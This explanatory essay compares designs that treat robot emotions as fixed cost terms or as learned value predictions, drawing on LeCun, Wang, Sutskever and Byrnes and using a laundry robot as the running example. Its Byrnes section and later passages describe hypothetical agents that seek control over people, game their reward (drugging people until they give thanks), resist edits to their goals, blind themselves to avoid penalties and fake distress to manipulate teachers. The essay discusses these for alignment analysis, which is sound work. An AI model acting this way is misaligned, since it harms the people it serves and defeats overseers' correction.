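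The best-known design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with several modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from a series of actions. An actor proposes actions, and a cost module scores each predicted state with a single number, the agent's discomfort. The cost has two parts:

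C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the discomfort of being in state s now. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which estimates future intrinsic costs. The agent tries to keep the total low, so smaller numbers in this example are better.

Suppose a household robot has to carry laundry to the basement. The stairs have a time cost of 1 and a 2% chance of a fall with a damage cost of 200, so their expected cost is 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 5. A slow but safe lift has a cost of 4. The actor first proposes the stairs, the world model predicts the outcome, and the cost module scores it. The actor then tries other plans until it finds the lift. It takes the first step of that plan, and the process starts again. For familiar trips, the agent can train a fast policy to copy its usual plans, and then act without computing the cost.

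The critic learns from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them. If the robot had a cost of 200 a few seconds after being on the top step, the critic raises the cost it predicts for that step. The memory can also hold imagined states, so a robot with a good world model could learn to fear the stairs without falling down them.

LeCun suggests that pain, pleasure and hunger in animals may come from something like the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation from something like the critic. He thinks agents of this type would "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". But his division isn't strict, because he includes "instinctive fears" of things such as dangerous heat or electricity in his list of what a robot's intrinsic cost should contain. Some fears, such as fear of fire, would then be partly goals, while others, such as fear of a staircase, would be predictions.

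He wants an intrinsic cost that neither learning nor outside modification can change. Otherwise, he warns, the agent's behaviour might collapse or drift towards something bad. For example, if learning could make any change that lowered the robot's discomfort, the quickest way to lower it would be to stop counting falls as damage.

This protection has a gap, because the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms and another module, the configurator, sets the weights:

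IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

If the configurator lowers the weight on damage from 1 to 0.1, the cost of a fall drops from 200 to 20. Once the critic has adjusted, the expected cost of the stairs is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the robot takes them, even though no term has changed. LeCun includes the weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal, so it is unclear how firmly the fixed terms would constrain a finished agent.

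LeCun has kept to the general plan since then. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, he told a panel that future systems will need emotions to set goals and understand consequences, which are roughly the jobs of his two cost modules. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in 2025 he predicted that objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails would be safe by construction, and compared the engineering to that of airplanes. By the time of LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he had moved to Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and still argued for agents that use a world model to search for actions that lead to a desired state.

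### Primary and secondary utilities

Wang's reinforcement learning model divides emotions in nearly the same way. Its innate primary utility function corresponds to LeCun's intrinsic cost, and its learned secondary utility function corresponds to his critic. As in LeCun's design, experience cannot erase the primary function. Experience can only satiate parts of it temporarily, which stops an animal from eating without limit.

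The learned parts of the two models work differently. Wang compares the primary function to a faucet and the secondary function to a cup that it fills. If the robot falls, the pain fills the cup for "stairs", and each harmless encounter with the stairs drains it a little. Fear can also spread from the stairs to the landing, but the stairs then lose as much as the landing gains. A critic, by contrast, can give the stairs and the landing a cost of 4 each if both predict a fall equally well. Wang's secondary function therefore stores good or bad feeling. It usually works like a prediction, but it could give the wrong answer where a true value estimate would not.

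Wang also explains why learned fears should fade slowly. A craving that leads nowhere can safely disappear, because the animal wastes only a little effort before it does. A useful fear produces the same evidence as a groundless one, since in both cases the animal stays away and nothing bad happens. If the fear drained quickly, the animal would go back and get hurt again. In Wang's model, pain is stronger and lasts longer than pleasure, so it fills the cup further and keeps the fear from draining too soon. An engineer could get a similar effect by having the critic lower its estimates of danger more slowly than it raises them.

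### Sutskever's value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, starts from a human case rather than an architecture. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described someone much like Elliot, who had lost their emotions and took hours to choose socks. Asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, he answered "some kind of a value function thing". He then refined this, suggesting that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has hard-coded.

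Sutskever finds value functions attractive because they let a learner judge its progress before the final result. A language model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, but a teenager learning to drive has a sense of how it is going from the start, without a teacher scoring each turn.

Patel remarked that emotions are surprisingly useful for something so simple, and Sutskever thinks their simplicity may be the reason. Complicated mechanisms can work very well in the situations they fit, but simple ones work tolerably in many, including a world very different from the one our ancestors lived in. He offered hunger as an exception, since it guides people badly when food is abundant, though he wasn't sure it counts as an emotion.

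Later in the interview he said that a value function makes learning more efficient, but conceded that an agent without one can still achieve the same things, "just more slowly". If emotions are value estimates, then an agent without them could, given enough time, do everything an agent with them can.

The laundry robot can immediately use a stored estimate of the expected damage from taking the stairs. Without one, it could simulate the descent each time it reached the stairs, but this would be slower because falls are rare and it would need many simulations. Even after 1,000 simulations, its estimate would typically be off by about 0.9. The true figure is 4, and the error is nearly as large as the difference of 1 that decides between the stairs and the lift.

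The concession is right about agents that can practise as often as they like. It is less convincing for an animal or robot with one body. A robot destroyed by its first fall cannot learn from falling, however much time it has. An estimate supplied in advance by evolution or a designer can help an agent avoid such a fall, which its own experience could not do at any speed. Sutskever's remark that the modulation is hard-coded points to this advantage, although he did not draw that conclusion.

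If emotions are components of the objective, extra thinking can't make up for losing them. An agent that has lost part of its objective wants something different, and thinking more only helps it get the wrong thing more efficiently. The exception is a fear whose penalty is exactly cancelled by later relief, as in potential-based reward shaping, which only speeds up learning. The difference matters to a designer trimming a system to save money, because removing a component of the objective can change what the agent is for, whereas removing a prediction makes it slower or less accurate.

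Sutskever also thought training on text might implicitly supply something like emotions. The emotion directions in language models make this more plausible, though nobody has shown that they work as a general value function.

### Byrnes's critique

LeCun's design depends on someone writing a good intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to do this. He accepts most of the architecture, which he thinks resembles the brain, and focuses on what goes into the intrinsic cost module.

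LeCun suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as terms in an agent's objective, and each gives a capable agent a reason to seek control over people. Suppose a robot's owner remembers to recharge it 95% of the time, and a flat battery carries a penalty of 100. Relying on the owner then has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the robot can get permanent access to the charger, by persuasion or otherwise, for an effort with a penalty of 2, it will do so. The same reasoning applies to pain if the owner might damage the robot, and to curiosity if the owner might give it nothing interesting to do. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals find the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gathering resources.

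Byrnes argues that leaving those three terms out may not solve the problem, because an agent may not learn well without curiosity, and many harmless-sounding goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. Treating AI systems well may not be enough either. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be excellent colleagues, but most people also have motives such as kindness and friendship. Someone without those motives may cooperate only while it benefits them, however well others treat them.

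LeCun proposes social drives that would make the agent enjoy human company and praise, feel good when people nearby are joyful and find their pain unpleasant. Byrnes objects that LeCun doesn't specify how these drives would work, and tries to fill in the details. Suppose people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze its weights and make it part of the intrinsic cost. A robot could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes doesn't predict this outcome, but uses it to show that a robot could score well without doing what its designers intended.

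Social goals are hard to measure in other designs besides LeCun's. According to *Artificial Emotion*, a robot can measure its battery level precisely but has no comparable measure for social emotions. The survey gives the example of conversational systems that learn which comforting phrases people rate highly but never get feedback on whether the comfort helped.

Byrnes's last step concerns situations unlike anything in training, where both cost modules can fail. The frozen network may misjudge a scene that no rater ever saw, and the critic may misjudge a plan that resembles nothing the robot has tried. Because the agent searches for plans with a low cost, it also selects for mistakes that make a plan's cost look low. Suppose all available plans are equally good and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem about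 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 better. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more inventive. In Byrnes's example, an agent that likes watching happy people learns to edit films until a strange texture sends its score far above anything that real people could produce.

One could penalise the agent for considering anything unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from inventing things or learning much.

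One commenter on the post noted that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help with unfamiliar images, but pointed out that the description keeps changing as the world model learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. If a variable means "a person is in pain" this year and something slightly different next year, the fixed module will still respond to it as if it had the old meaning. Another commenter suggested that the cost module could be mostly fixed instead of completely fixed. Developers could update it rarely and cautiously, and slow the world model's learning too, so that both parts and the people overseeing them keep pace with one another. This would reduce the mismatch, but the agent would lose much of its ability to learn while in use.

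A third proposal was to score outcomes by how people would judge them now, if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This would rule out the heroin, since hardly anyone would approve of it in advance. Byrnes accepts that LeCun's sketch can be improved in such ways, but the agent would still need a critic that applied the new standard correctly to unfamiliar plans. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can get around even a perfectly protected cost function by controlling what it sees or remembers, much as people avoid learning things that would make them feel guilty.

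Byrnes concludes that LeCun's sketch, built as described, would almost definitely lead to AI that wants to kill us, and that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives us strong reason to expect otherwise. The second conclusion is well supported, because whoever wants to build the agent has to show that it would be safe, and a few phrases about empathy do not show that. The first conclusion needs further argument. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger without being dangerous, so the danger also depends on how far ahead an agent can plan, what else it wants and what its overseers can detect. The critique is also a serious objection to LeCun's promise of safety by construction, because guardrails are themselves cost terms that someone has to specify. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists the violation of hard-coded constraints among the intrinsic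 costs, along with damage.

In the comments, Byrnes guessed that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but added that nobody knows what those lines are. His estimate agrees with Sutskever's hunch that emotions may be simple enough for people to map.

### Two ways to make a robot afraid

Treating fear as a prediction does not remove the incentives that worry Byrnes, because an agent that only predicts damage will still try to avoid it. But whether fear is a goal or a prediction affects how the agent can go wrong and what people can do about it. For example, two versions of the laundry robot are both penalized for damage and learn to predict it, but the second also receives a fixed penalty of 5 for being near a drop. Later, the owner fits grips to the stairs, which cut the chance of a fall from 2% to 0.1%, and both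 robots update their estimates accordingly.

| | Stairs without grips | Stairs with grips | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear is only a prediction | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 4 |
| Being near a drop also costs 5 | 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 0.2 + 5 = 6.2 | 4 |

Both robots use the lift at first. After the owner fits the grips, only the first one changes to the stairs. Five questions bring out the practical differences between them:

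| | Fear is only a prediction | Fear is also a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| What must the designer specify? | What counts as damage, and how bad it is | Also what counts as a drop, and how bad it is to be near one |
| What can the robot learn? | Where falls are likely | How to avoid drops, but not whether they deserve the fixed cost |
| How does a mistake show itself? | In prediction errors, if the robot visits the stairs | In behaviour that people find odd |
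| Can anyone correct it after training? | Yes, with new experience | Only by changing the cost |
| What if someone removes the fear? | The robot takes bad risks | The robot still avoids the falls it can predict |

The designer of the first robot has to specify sensors that detect damage and a scale for how serious it is. The second robot also needs a drop detector, and its designer has to foresee the conditions the detector will operate in. A detector that relies on reflected light might register a black rug as a drop, and the robot would then not clean the living room.

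**What to learn.** The first robot can learn for itself that wet tiles and loose cables are dangerous too. But if it learns only from its own accidents, it will descend the stairs 50 times on average before its first fall. With a learning rate of 0.1, that fall raises its estimate from 0 to 20, which is five times too high. The robot then always takes the lift, so it never corrects the estimate. The second robot is careful from the first day. A designer can combine these advantages by giving the first robot a starting estimate of 4 for the stairs. The robot is then protected from the start and can still revise the estimate.

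**How mistakes appear.** If the first robot overestimates the danger, every safe descent produces a prediction error that an engineer can see in the logs. If the second robot's fixed penalty is wrong, it may have no prediction errors, because it expects a penalty of 5 near the stairs and gets exactly that. The fault is a mismatch between the penalty and what the owner wants, which only a person can notice. The second robot might also point its camera at the ceiling to avoid the penalty, just as the earlier agent could shut its eyes near the dog. That would remove the fear and make a fall more likely.

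**Correction after training.** Suppose the first robot has not noticed the grips. If the owner guides it safely down the stairs three times, its estimate of the expected damage falls from 4 to about 2.9 and it then chooses the stairs by itself. This ease of correction is also a weakness, because even without grips, three descents would all be safe 94% of the time and would lower its estimate just as much. Safe descents do not lower the fixed cost, which is an advantage where the danger is real and rare. To correct that cost, someone must edit it and then retrain the critic, which learned to predict the old one. LeCun's rule forbids even the designer to edit the cost, so it would block repairs as well as harmful changes. Byrnes would add that a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to resist the edit because, judged by its present goals, having different ones would be worse.

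Removing the fear takes away the first robot's estimate, so it considers only the time saved and takes the original stairs, at a true average cost of 5 instead of 4. It still counts damage as a cost, so it can learn the fear again. The second robot loses the fixed cost but keeps its prediction of falls, so it still uses the lift until the grips are in place and then saves 2.8 on every trip. Removal would be much more serious if the designer had used the fixed cost as a substitute for a damage term. That robot would have no reason to avoid falling and could not learn one from experience.

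### Showing a robot's fear to its owner

People often misjudge what a robot has learned when they go by its behavior. Hilpert and colleagues began with 816 statements from people who had watched learning agents. Many of these people mistook exploration for aimlessness or concluded that a failing robot was learning nothing. The researchers' Insight signal averages the size of a robot's recent prediction errors. In the simulations, its largest peaks came during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly increased, so a teacher who saw them might have been more patient.

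As the robot improved, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start of its route, because the robot was learning which earlier steps led to the reward. Insight was highest on average when the robot broke a vase. It stayed high there even late in training because the robot avoided the vases and so had few chances to improve its estimates. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma, but warn against taking the word literally.

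They suggest that such a trace could explain why a robot avoids a corner that is now empty. A display of the robot's value estimates would probably explain this better. A robot that stays out of the corner has no prediction errors there, so its current Insight can't explain the avoidance, but its value estimate for the corner is still low, and the display would show that. Insight also doesn't distinguish good errors from bad ones, so the robot would show the same signal after a fall and after an unexpected success.

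When the laundry robot hesitates at the stairs and shows "fear", its owner needs to know whether the fear reflects an estimate of damage or a fixed aversion to stairs. If it reflects an estimate, the owner can check it, point out the grips or guide the robot down. If the aversion is fixed, reassurance won't help and the owner should call the manufacturer. A trembling arm would look the same in both cases, so two separate readings would be more informative, one for "expects damage here" and one for "built to avoid this".

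A display of either kind must also reflect what drives the robot's behaviour. For transparency, *Artificial Emotion* requires that the system record and report the relevant variables at the time of the decision, and that its expressions match its behaviour. Expressiveness alone can slow work down. In an assembly experiment by Hamacher and colleagues, cited in the survey, people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but took significantly longer to finish the task with it.

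Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested whether Insight helps human teachers, and they name three risks. People may credit an emotional robot with more ability or feeling than it has, and those from different cultures, or who are neurodivergent, may interpret the signal differently. A robot could also use signs of distress to get more feedback from its teachers. This manipulation becomes more likely if the robot learns from how people respond. If the owner carries the laundry whenever the robot looks frightened, a robot that controls its own display will learn to look frightened more often, and the display will no longer reflect its estimates. Designers can reduce this risk by computing the display directly from the critic, outside the robot's control, though the robot might still learn to seek out situations in which it looks afraid.

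### What a designer can decide without waiting for psychology

An engineer can decide where to put a robot's fear by asking whether the thing the robot would avoid is bad in itself, by the standards of the people it serves. The answer doesn't depend on whether human fear is a goal or a prediction. A broken casing is bad in itself, so damage belongs in the cost. A staircase matters only because of what might happen on it, so it belongs in the critic, with a cautious starting estimate. There are two main exceptions. Dangers that the robot could not survive learning about can also go in the cost, and the instinctive fears of fire and dangerous voltage that LeCun proposes are sensible examples. Agents too limited to learn a good estimate sometimes do better with a goal that differs from their designer's.

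Without relying on a theory of human emotion, a designer can also decide who may change the cost and how, keep separate records of costs and estimates, and run the tests with grips, cameras and removed fears before selling the robot.

Social motives are different because engineers who want an agent to care about people as people care about each other have only one working example to copy, which is humans. Byrnes's question of how that example works remains unanswered. In December 2025, Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. It matters a great deal to that project whether compassion is an innate motive, a prediction people learn from being cared for, or some of each.
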